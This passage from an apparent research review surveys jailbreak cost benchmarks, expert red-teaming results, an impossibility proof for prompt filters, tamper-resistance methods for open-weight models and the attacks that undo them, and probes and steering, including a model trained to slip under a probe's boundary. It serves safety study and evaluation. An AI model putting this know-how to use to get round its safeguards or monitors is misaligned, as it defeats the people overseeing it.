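| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The cost estimate is roughly the price of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that work. If a test costs $2 and one candidate in 50 works, an attacker can expect to spend about $100. Timm and colleagues also correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of the same trick are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses.

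For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. A true success rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce zero successes in 1,000 random tries, so the test can suggest a minimum cost but no maximum. This method might never find a jailbreak, however much the attacker spends. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend on what each company charges for its model, so doubling the price would make a model look twice as hard to break.

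FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the result for Grok sound worse than the technical report does. It claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, a jailbreak only has to pass the threshold in one domain, and the expert's candidates produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

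Grading errors also affect the counts. Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as a jailbreak. The ten jailbreaks found for Grok 4.3 show that the misses can't be spread quite evenly, but the absence of any for Grok 4.5 in biology is still weaker evidence than it looks. The zeros for Claude and GPT are less doubtful, because people read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second check.

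Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which is the most important limit of their work. They fixed all their candidate attacks in advance, whereas a determined attacker would learn from each refusal. They therefore call their standard a minimum, which a model can meet without being secure. Failing it shows that a model lacks defences its competitors already use.

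### What experts can still break

The UK AI Security Institute uses adaptive attacks, in which skilled people work on one system until they break it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

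Jailbreaking did become harder. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first model took 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. This compares only two models in one of the best-defended domains, so it doesn't establish a rate of progress for the industry.

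Progress was uneven. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies and the institute attribute the gains mainly to companies' investment in defences, such as separate classifiers.

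Experts continued to jailbreak new models in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the attacks that testers reported.

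FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either of these models. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks, while the institute's experts could invent new ones. GPT-5.6 had also received fixes by the time FAR.AI tested it. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to whether a casual attacker will succeed, and the institute's is more relevant to the threat from a skilled team.

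Results given in hours, dollars and vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries cannot be converted into one another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for individual jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Added capability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating even if anyone can find it. The scale is a draft, and the forum advises against relying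 on it yet.

### Why a weaker filter cannot catch everything

Better engineering can close known gaps, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any prompt filter could close every gap. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that let ordinary prompts through and need much less computing time than the model they protect. They prove that for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They regard faster filters as the realistic case because a company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place.

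The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on them. One well-known design asks for the value of

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$, and $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with $r$, square it, take the remainder and repeat this $t$ times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

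Take $n = 77 = 7 \times 11$, with $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Ten squarings modulo 77 give 16. The maker can instead divide the exponent, $2^{10} = 1024$, by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which leaves a remainder of 4, and get the same answer directly from $2^4 = 16$. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use an $n$ that no known method can factor in a reasonable time.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction inside a prompt that otherwise looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the faster filter does not. Without solving the puzzle, the filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one, so if it accepts innocent prompts, it will accept this one too.

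This result shows that, in principle, there are models that no weaker prompt filter can protect. The model in the proof looks for locked instructions and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has this weakness.

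The theorem also covers only filters that read prompts. If the model's answer openly explains how to make a nerve agent, a filter that reads answers can block it no matter how the prompt hid the request. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is easy when the harm is easy to recognise. They prove a second theorem for harm that is harder to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. In that theorem, the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle, and even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail to detect it. A recipe for a nerve agent is closer to the easy case, unless the answer is disguised too.

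Anthropic's final system falls partly outside both theorems because its probe reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues assume a filter without access to the model's internals, and they conclude that safety requires more than such filters. A probe takes little compute to run, but it uses computation the model has already done, so it is not limited in the same way as a small separate classifier.

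### Making attacks expensive

Most defenders don't claim that they can block every prompt. They aim to make jailbreaks require more resources than attackers have, and to catch people who keep trying. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes this position even though he has published a proof that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding that prompt. Vassilev recommends constant testing, quick updates after each discovery and preparations to limit the damage. His stated goal is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

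Detection can make jailbreaking considerably harder. Anthropic paid its testers to keep trying, and they made about 198,000 attempts for each high-risk vulnerability they found in the final system. If a service instead closed an account after every 1,000 hostile queries on average, an attacker no more efficient than the testers would lose about 200 accounts before finding one vulnerability. Skilled attackers would need fewer attempts, but each attempt would still give the company a chance to notice them.

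This defence has weaknesses. Attackers can open new accounts or spread their attempts over time. Some of the building blocks in FAR.AI's test worked on several models, so an attacker could do part of the work on a service with weaker monitoring. Companies also can't close an account over a single flag, because the system flags one ordinary query in 2,000 and a legitimate biologist may set off many flags. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without making thousands of suspicious attempts.

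Attackers can also switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how an attacker refused by one model tries others until they give up, attract attention or find one that breaks. If Grok 4.5 can do what the attacker needs, the attack costs $58, however well Claude Fable 5 is defended. Strong safeguards on the best models matter most for abilities that weaker models lack. Even then the protection is temporary, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

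## Tamper resistance: holding a rule against people who have the weights

Classifiers and account bans can restrict users, but not someone running a private copy of the model, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out for open-weight models. The only rules left in that copy are those trained into the weights, and more training can change them.

### How a little training removes a refusal

Ordinary safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, according to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025), which cites *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) as evidence. Each step is a small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples. Refusal training makes the opening words of a refusal probable, and a few steps on examples of compliance can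 make them improbable again. This process isn't specific to dangerous requests, so it can also remove other trained rules, such as the political content rules in Chinese models.

A business that fine-tunes a model on harmless text to suit its own work may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made open-weight models more willing to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability. But they reported results from the training settings that did the most damage, so a typical business would probably see a smaller effect.

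One explanation is that refusal training leaves most of what a model knows in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argue that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over older abilities. A model pre-trained on text about nerve agents still has that knowledge after it learns to refuse, so an attacker only has to remove the wrapper to get at it.

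Fine-tuning through a company's service gives an attacker less freedom than fine-tuning a downloaded copy. The company can screen the training examples, mix in examples of refusals, test or repair the finished model, and decline to run it. Screening isn't reliable, because researchers have produced training sets that pass such checks and still make a model behave harmfully. But the company keeps the altered model on its own servers and can withdraw it. The developer can't intervene once someone has downloaded a copy, so all of the protection has to be in the weights at release.

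### What tamper resistance measures

Tamper resistance is the amount of work it takes to bring the forbidden behaviour back. Researchers usually count training steps. Let $L(\theta_t)$ be the model's error on the forbidden task after $t$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be an error low enough for the attacker's purpose. The recovery time is then

$$\tau = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\}$$

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this kind in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They add that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest attack it is meant to cover. If nine attacks fail after 1,000 steps and a tenth succeeds after 50, the recovery time is at most 50 steps.

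Computing power is a better measure of an attack's cost than the number of steps, because one step can cover four short questions or hundreds of pages. The attacker also needs the model to stay useful. When Hossain and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B to comply with harmful requests as fully as possible, its accuracy on a general test fell from 59% to 18%, so its help would be worth little. In their main results they therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's general score by no more than a tenth.

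### Unlearning, and training against simulated attacks

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, while unlearning is further training that tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Someone who could answer them all would be closer to dangerous knowledge, though the questions themselves are not dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

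Tamirisa and colleagues applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Meta's Llama 3 8B. The model's score on the biology questions fell from 70.5% to about 30%. After fine-tuning attacks it averaged more than 60% again, because the methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to access rather than removing it.

Their own method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), brings the attack into training:

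1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much of the forbidden ability the copy has regained.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's handling of ordinary text close to what it was.

They repeated this loop 750 times. In symbols, TAR looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

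$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average harm left after a simulated attack, the second is the damage to ordinary use, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each one counts.

The choice of $L_{\text{harm}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier approach maximised the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded. TAR instead trains the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token. This defence eventually held through all 64 steps.

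| Version of Llama 3 8B | General knowledge before attack | Biology questions before attack | Biology questions after attack (average of 26 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Most of these attacks ran for 500 steps. In chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR's average scores after attack were 27.1% and 28.6%, also close to guessing. TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

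TAR was less safe than its average results suggest, because an attacker can try many methods and keep the one that works. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model scoring 30% or below, but six raised its score above 50%, and the most effective attack reached 68%, nearly the score of the unprotected model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less resistant to kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training, and they expect developers could patch such gaps one at a time.

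TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge restricted. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### Making a model break when someone alters it

A self-destructing model is meant to lose its general usefulness if someone trains it towards harm. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for an older type of language model, and a 2025 method called SEAM applies it to chat models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains how it works.

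SEAM relies on gradients. A gradient lists how fast the error would rise if each weight increased, and a training step moves every weight the opposite way. SEAM computes one gradient for harmful tasks, $g_h$, and one for ordinary tasks, $g_o$. It then trains the model to make the two point in opposite directions, which means pushing their cosine similarity towards −1:

$$\cos(g_h, g_o) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_o}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_o\|}$$

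In a model with two weights, the gradients might be $g_h = (2, -1)$ and $g_o = (-2, 1)$. A step of size 0.1 that reduces the harmful error changes the weights by $(-0.2, 0.1)$. The harmful error falls by about $0.5$, and the error on ordinary tasks rises by the same amount. If this pattern continued, an attacker who trained the model to help with weapons would also make it worse at chemistry or at writing sentences.

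However, self-destruction ruins only the copy under attack. Anyone with the original file can try again with a different method, so self-destruction protects a model only if every practical attack triggers it.

### How these defences fared when others attacked them

Much of TAR's protection seems to come from damage to the model. Hossain and colleagues tested the official TAR weights, which scored about 18% on a general test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. About 8 points of the loss came from failing to answer in the requested form, and the rest came from wrong answers.

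Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) reached a similar result in *TamperTest* by scoring models throughout an attack. At regular points over 500 steps, they multiplied a model's safety (the share of WMDP biology questions it got wrong) by its capability (its average accuracy on general tests), then averaged the products. Multiplying prevents a useless model from earning a high score for being harmless. TAR scored 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and its overall score of 0.145 was the lowest of 11 models. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. They used only 100 questions per test and four attacks, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

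TamperBench is the broadest of these tests. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and used 40 combinations of training settings for each kind. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing help). For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while preserving nearly all of the model's general ability. The highest score for the published TAR model was 0.12 lower than for the unprotected model.

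They also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Their own version of TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defences cut general accuracy on the Llama models from around 40% to below 10%, and the harmful behaviour still came back.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful for a company's fine-tuning service, where harmful examples may be a small part of a customer's data. It's little help against someone who has the weights and can train on harmful examples alone. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left scores of 0.82 or more.

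Most of the models in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) have 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results might not apply to larger ones. In a preliminary check, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version, so size alone gave no protection in that check. The ranking of defences is less settled. The paper's February abstract named a method called Triplet as the leading defence, but the August conference version no longer does.

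All but one of these attacks involve training, as do the defences against them. Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could skip the training by using two techniques that were already well known. One edits the weights directly, and the other only controls how the model's answer begins. On one set of harmful requests, a Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM gave harmful answers to 2% before the weight edit and 73% after it. Without SEAM, the figures were 13% and 85%.

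The SEAM model did not self-destruct after a version of the edit. It scored 61.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 63% before. This makes sense because SEAM rearranges gradients, which the edit doesn't follow. TAR kept harmful answers to 26%, but its model's general score was only 47%, compared with 68% for the unprotected model.

The 73% figure somewhat favours the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer. A single variant, chosen in advance by testing on other requests, still succeeded 58% of the time. In a separate test, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 73% of requests with SEAM and 77% without it, so the trap also did little against the attack it was designed for. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM themselves on the data that TAR used, and the original version of SEAM might do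 better.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found the same weakness in a smaller Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Attacks that involved no training also substantially increased harmful answers from SafeLM, whose developers had built safety into its pre-training.

A defence can include the weight edit in its simulated attacks, as TAR does with fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, and reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining this training with TAR gave the best overall result of the versions they compared, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests and the edit on 67%. They conclude that hiding harmful knowledge behind refusals will not be enough and that a robust safeguard has to eliminate it.

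### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning about hazardous biology by filtering documents on the subject out of its training data. A simple program first searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the pre-training documents. A small classifier then decided which of the others to keep. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

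O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filter would also have removed legitimate biology, and they say they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A model like this would presumably be less useful to a vaccine researcher.

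The filtered models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of the defences they compared, which developers add after pre-training. They left out TAR because it is expensive and delicate, and because other researchers had already found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

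The attack is still small compared with the original training. It used 300 million tokens against 550 billion, or about one part in 1,800. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times 6.9\ \text{billion} \times 300\ \text{million} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

One H100, the kind of chip O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering, could do this in about nine hours at 40% of its top speed. The attacker would also need to collect the text and might have to try several settings. But a well-funded group could afford to train for much longer than in the test, and the result doesn't show how well a filtered model would resist that much training.

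O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use hazardous facts placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences or combinations they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents supplied in the prompt.

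The method is better suited to a rule against helping with bioweapons, which requires specialised facts that a developer can leave out of the training data, than to a rule against insulting people, because any model that understands language well enough to recognise an insult could write one. The developer also has to choose the forbidden topics before pre-training, and can't use the method to repair a model that is already public.

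O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they did not aim to match leading models of the same size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data. Their experiments don't show how much this would weaken the defence.

### Does filtering itself slow an attacker down?

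Rosati and colleagues challenge the interpretation of these results. They accept that filtering removes information, but argue that this doesn't guarantee slow recovery. How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights implement its behaviour, and two models with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs but learn at very different speeds.

A model with two weights shows this. Let its output be

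$$f(x) = abx$$

The settings $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ both give 0 for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by using the model. Now train each towards an output of 1 at $x = 1$, with the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2$ and a step size of 0.01. At the start, the gradient for $b$ is $(f-1)a = -a$, so the first step raises $b$ to $0.01a$. The gradient for $a$ is $(f-1)b = 0$, so $a$ stays the same. The new output is

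$$f(1) = a \times 0.01a = 0.01a^2$$

This is 0.01 when $a = 1$ and 1 when $a = 10$. The model with $a = 10$ reaches the target in a single step, while the model with $a = 1$ needs about 60 steps to get halfway. Neither model contained any information about the target beforehand.

The setting $(0, 0)$ also outputs 0, but both of its gradients are zero, so ordinary training would never move it. An attacker could defeat it by changing one weight by hand before training, yet it would look perfectly tamper-resistant if resistance were measured by counting training steps.

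Rosati and colleagues give a general proof that a developer can't guarantee a recovery time longer than one training step based only on how much information about the forbidden task a model contains. Such a guarantee has to hold for every set of weights with the same amount of information, including the one that learns fastest, and they construct a model with no information about its target that learns it in one step. A developer might still be able to guarantee more by also limiting how fast the weights can change the output.

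They then tested two of the Deep Ignorance models, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one. They rescaled some weights without changing any output beyond rounding, and fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions. They used another 100 questions to test what the models had learned beyond the training questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 other questions |
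|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, where the filtered model scored 69.3% and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When slowed down, the unfiltered model needed 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy, more than the 150 the filtered model needed without rescaling. An attacker could rescale the model in a single pass over some of the weights, without extra data or training.

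The result was weaker on the other 100 questions, where the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. These scores matter more to an attacker, because a model can improve on its training questions by memorising the answers. Rescaling removed about 9 of the 15 points that separated the two models. The remaining 6 points amount to six questions, too few to show whether a real difference was left.

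The experiment also lacks the most informative comparison, which is between filtered and unfiltered models that have both been sped up. Rosati and colleagues made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. By their own argument, a fair test compares each model in its fastest form. If rescaling also made the unfiltered model learn faster, filtering might still give an advantage.

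The experiments were also small. Each result is an average of three runs, each with 293 updates on 1,172 questions, while O'Brien and colleagues tested up to 10,000 steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether filtering holds over a long attack. Rosati and colleagues claim at one point that the original findings are "simply artifacts" of how the weights express the model. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion they give elsewhere, which is limited to these runs and this amount of training.

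A simpler way to speed up an attack is to take larger steps. In the two-weight model, $(1, 0)$ with a step size of 1 reaches the target as quickly as $(10, 0)$ with a step size of 0.01. In a large network, rescaling makes some weights learn faster and others slower, so no single step size has the same effect. But Rosati and colleagues used only one step size on the Deep Ignorance models, so changing the step size alone might have produced part of the gain they got from rescaling.

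They did vary the step size in an experiment on unlearning. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles and then made it unlearn two of the topics. In one run, the model relearned them in 280 steps, while a rescaled copy with the same outputs needed only 25. Of the three step sizes tried, the largest worked best for both versions, so an even larger one might have narrowed the gap. Still, a count of 280 steps would have greatly overstated the work an attacker needed.

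Filtering is probably still the strongest of these defences, because a weight-holder has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge it still has. Rosati and colleagues weaken the case for treating a step count as a guarantee. A tester who reports that a model resisted 10,000 steps should also report which step sizes and which equivalent forms of the weights the attacks used.

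### What a developer can do before release

A developer who publishes weights has to assume that someone will remove the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues accept this, even though Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, develops open-weight models. They point out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

Before release, the developer can still remove the model's safeguards and test what it does without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software for this. When it appeared in July 2025, there was no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were testing thoroughly in this way, and Meta generally published no figures for dangerous abilities in its Llama models.

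Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and access controls can reduce some of the risk. They also note that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that misuse is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These groups can run the longest attacks, so a safeguard that only increases the number of training steps an attacker needs is least effective against them.

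## Interpretability-based control: reading and steering internal states

Developers can train a rule into a model, or try to train a capability out of it, without knowing how the network represents either one. Interpretability research tries to find out, mostly by studying activations. Many people hope this knowledge will make rules enforceable, a hope that conflates three tasks. The first is reading a state, such as detecting from the activations that a conversation has turned to nerve agents. This requires only a pattern that goes along with the behaviour. The second is changing a state, such as altering the activations so that the model refuses. This requires a pattern that causes the behaviour. The third is certifying that no input will ever get the model to help, which requires a complete account of every way the behaviour could arise.

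### Reading a state with a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant that shifts the score. Training sets $w$ and $b$ from examples that people or other models have labelled, and leaves the main model unchanged. For example, a layer might have two activations and a probe with $w = (1.5, -2)$ and $b = -1$. If a harmful text produces $h = (2, 0.5)$, the score is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ and $p$ is about 0.73. If a harmless text produces $h = (1, 1)$, the score is −1.5 and $p$ is about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the harmful text.

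The main drawback of a probe is false alarms. It doesn't reduce the model's general ability, because it changes nothing in the model, and it needs very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

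The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ catches some jailbreak attempts that external classifiers miss, even though it was trained on a classifier's labels. The researchers used the same jailbreak records to choose the weights for combining the probe and classifier scores and to test the result. This usually inflates results, but a plain average of the two scores did almost as well.

Google DeepMind found something similar for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with hacking. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their table of results shows how much the design of a probe matters:

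| Detector | Long prompts with a hidden attack: missed | Known jailbreaks: missed | Attacks rewritten as stories: missed | Harmless security questions: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage stands out. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because there are more scores that could be wrongly high. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless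 long prompts.

The 42.5% is the most worrying figure for the selected probe. Google calls this test adaptive, but in the final version a language model rewrote each request only once, so a persistent attacker could do better. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their work has still informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

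A probe's effectiveness also depends on where it reads activations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested five kinds of defence that rely on the activations at the end of the prompt. All five failed when the attacker could write the opening of the model's answer, because the activations at that point resembled those of harmless cooperation. The paper proposes reading the first few tokens of the response instead.

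### When the model changes under the probe

A developer could also train a model to avoid whatever a probe flags, but the model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows this happening in a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had already been removed. Within the first few training steps, the activations for harmful and harmless answers all moved in the same direction, until the harmful ones fell on the safe side of the probe's fixed boundary.

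In the two-activation example, suppose training shifts every activation by $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Each score drops by 2.5, so the harmful text now scores −1.5, which is what the harmless text scored before, and the probe no longer flags it. The harmless text now scores −4, so the gap between them is unchanged, and raising $b$ by 2.5 would repair the probe. In the experiment, refitting the probe during training kept it working. One model trained this way answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe.

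Ordinary changes to a model are less damaging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes trained on base models from four families to later versions of those models. The direction that marked harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees, yet the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model should therefore recheck its probes on each altered version, using both harmful and harmless prompts.

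### Changing a state by steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to find $v$ is to record activations on examples with and without a behaviour, such as refusing, and subtract the second average from the first. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, with positive values pushing the model towards the behaviour and negative values pushing it away.

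Developers can't assume that a direction that reliably detects a behaviour will also stop it when used for steering. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* compared the weights of its harm-detecting probe with the direction that steers a model towards refusal. In Gemma 2, a Google model, the cosine similarity between them was only 0.112, or about 84 degrees apart, though this was still well above chance.

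Steering can leave general ability mostly intact. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B steered with the best method tested scored within about 3 points of the unsteered model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Another method made the model worse at conversation when used to steer it towards honesty.

Such tests can miss weakened safeguards, which are the damage that matters most here. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often under steering, while scores on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5%, though one score moved by 12.3 points. The mostly stable scores suggest that steering weakened the safeguards specifically rather than making the model worse at everything.

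Side effects like this seem to be common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. The effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For instance, strengthening behaviour A might strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. The obvious predictor, how similar two steering directions are, explained at most 23% of the pattern. The paper offers a better forecasting method, which could help a developer decide what to test first. But anyone who steers a model towards politeness, for example, would still have to retest whether it refuses to help with nerve agents.

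### Training that disrupts harmful states

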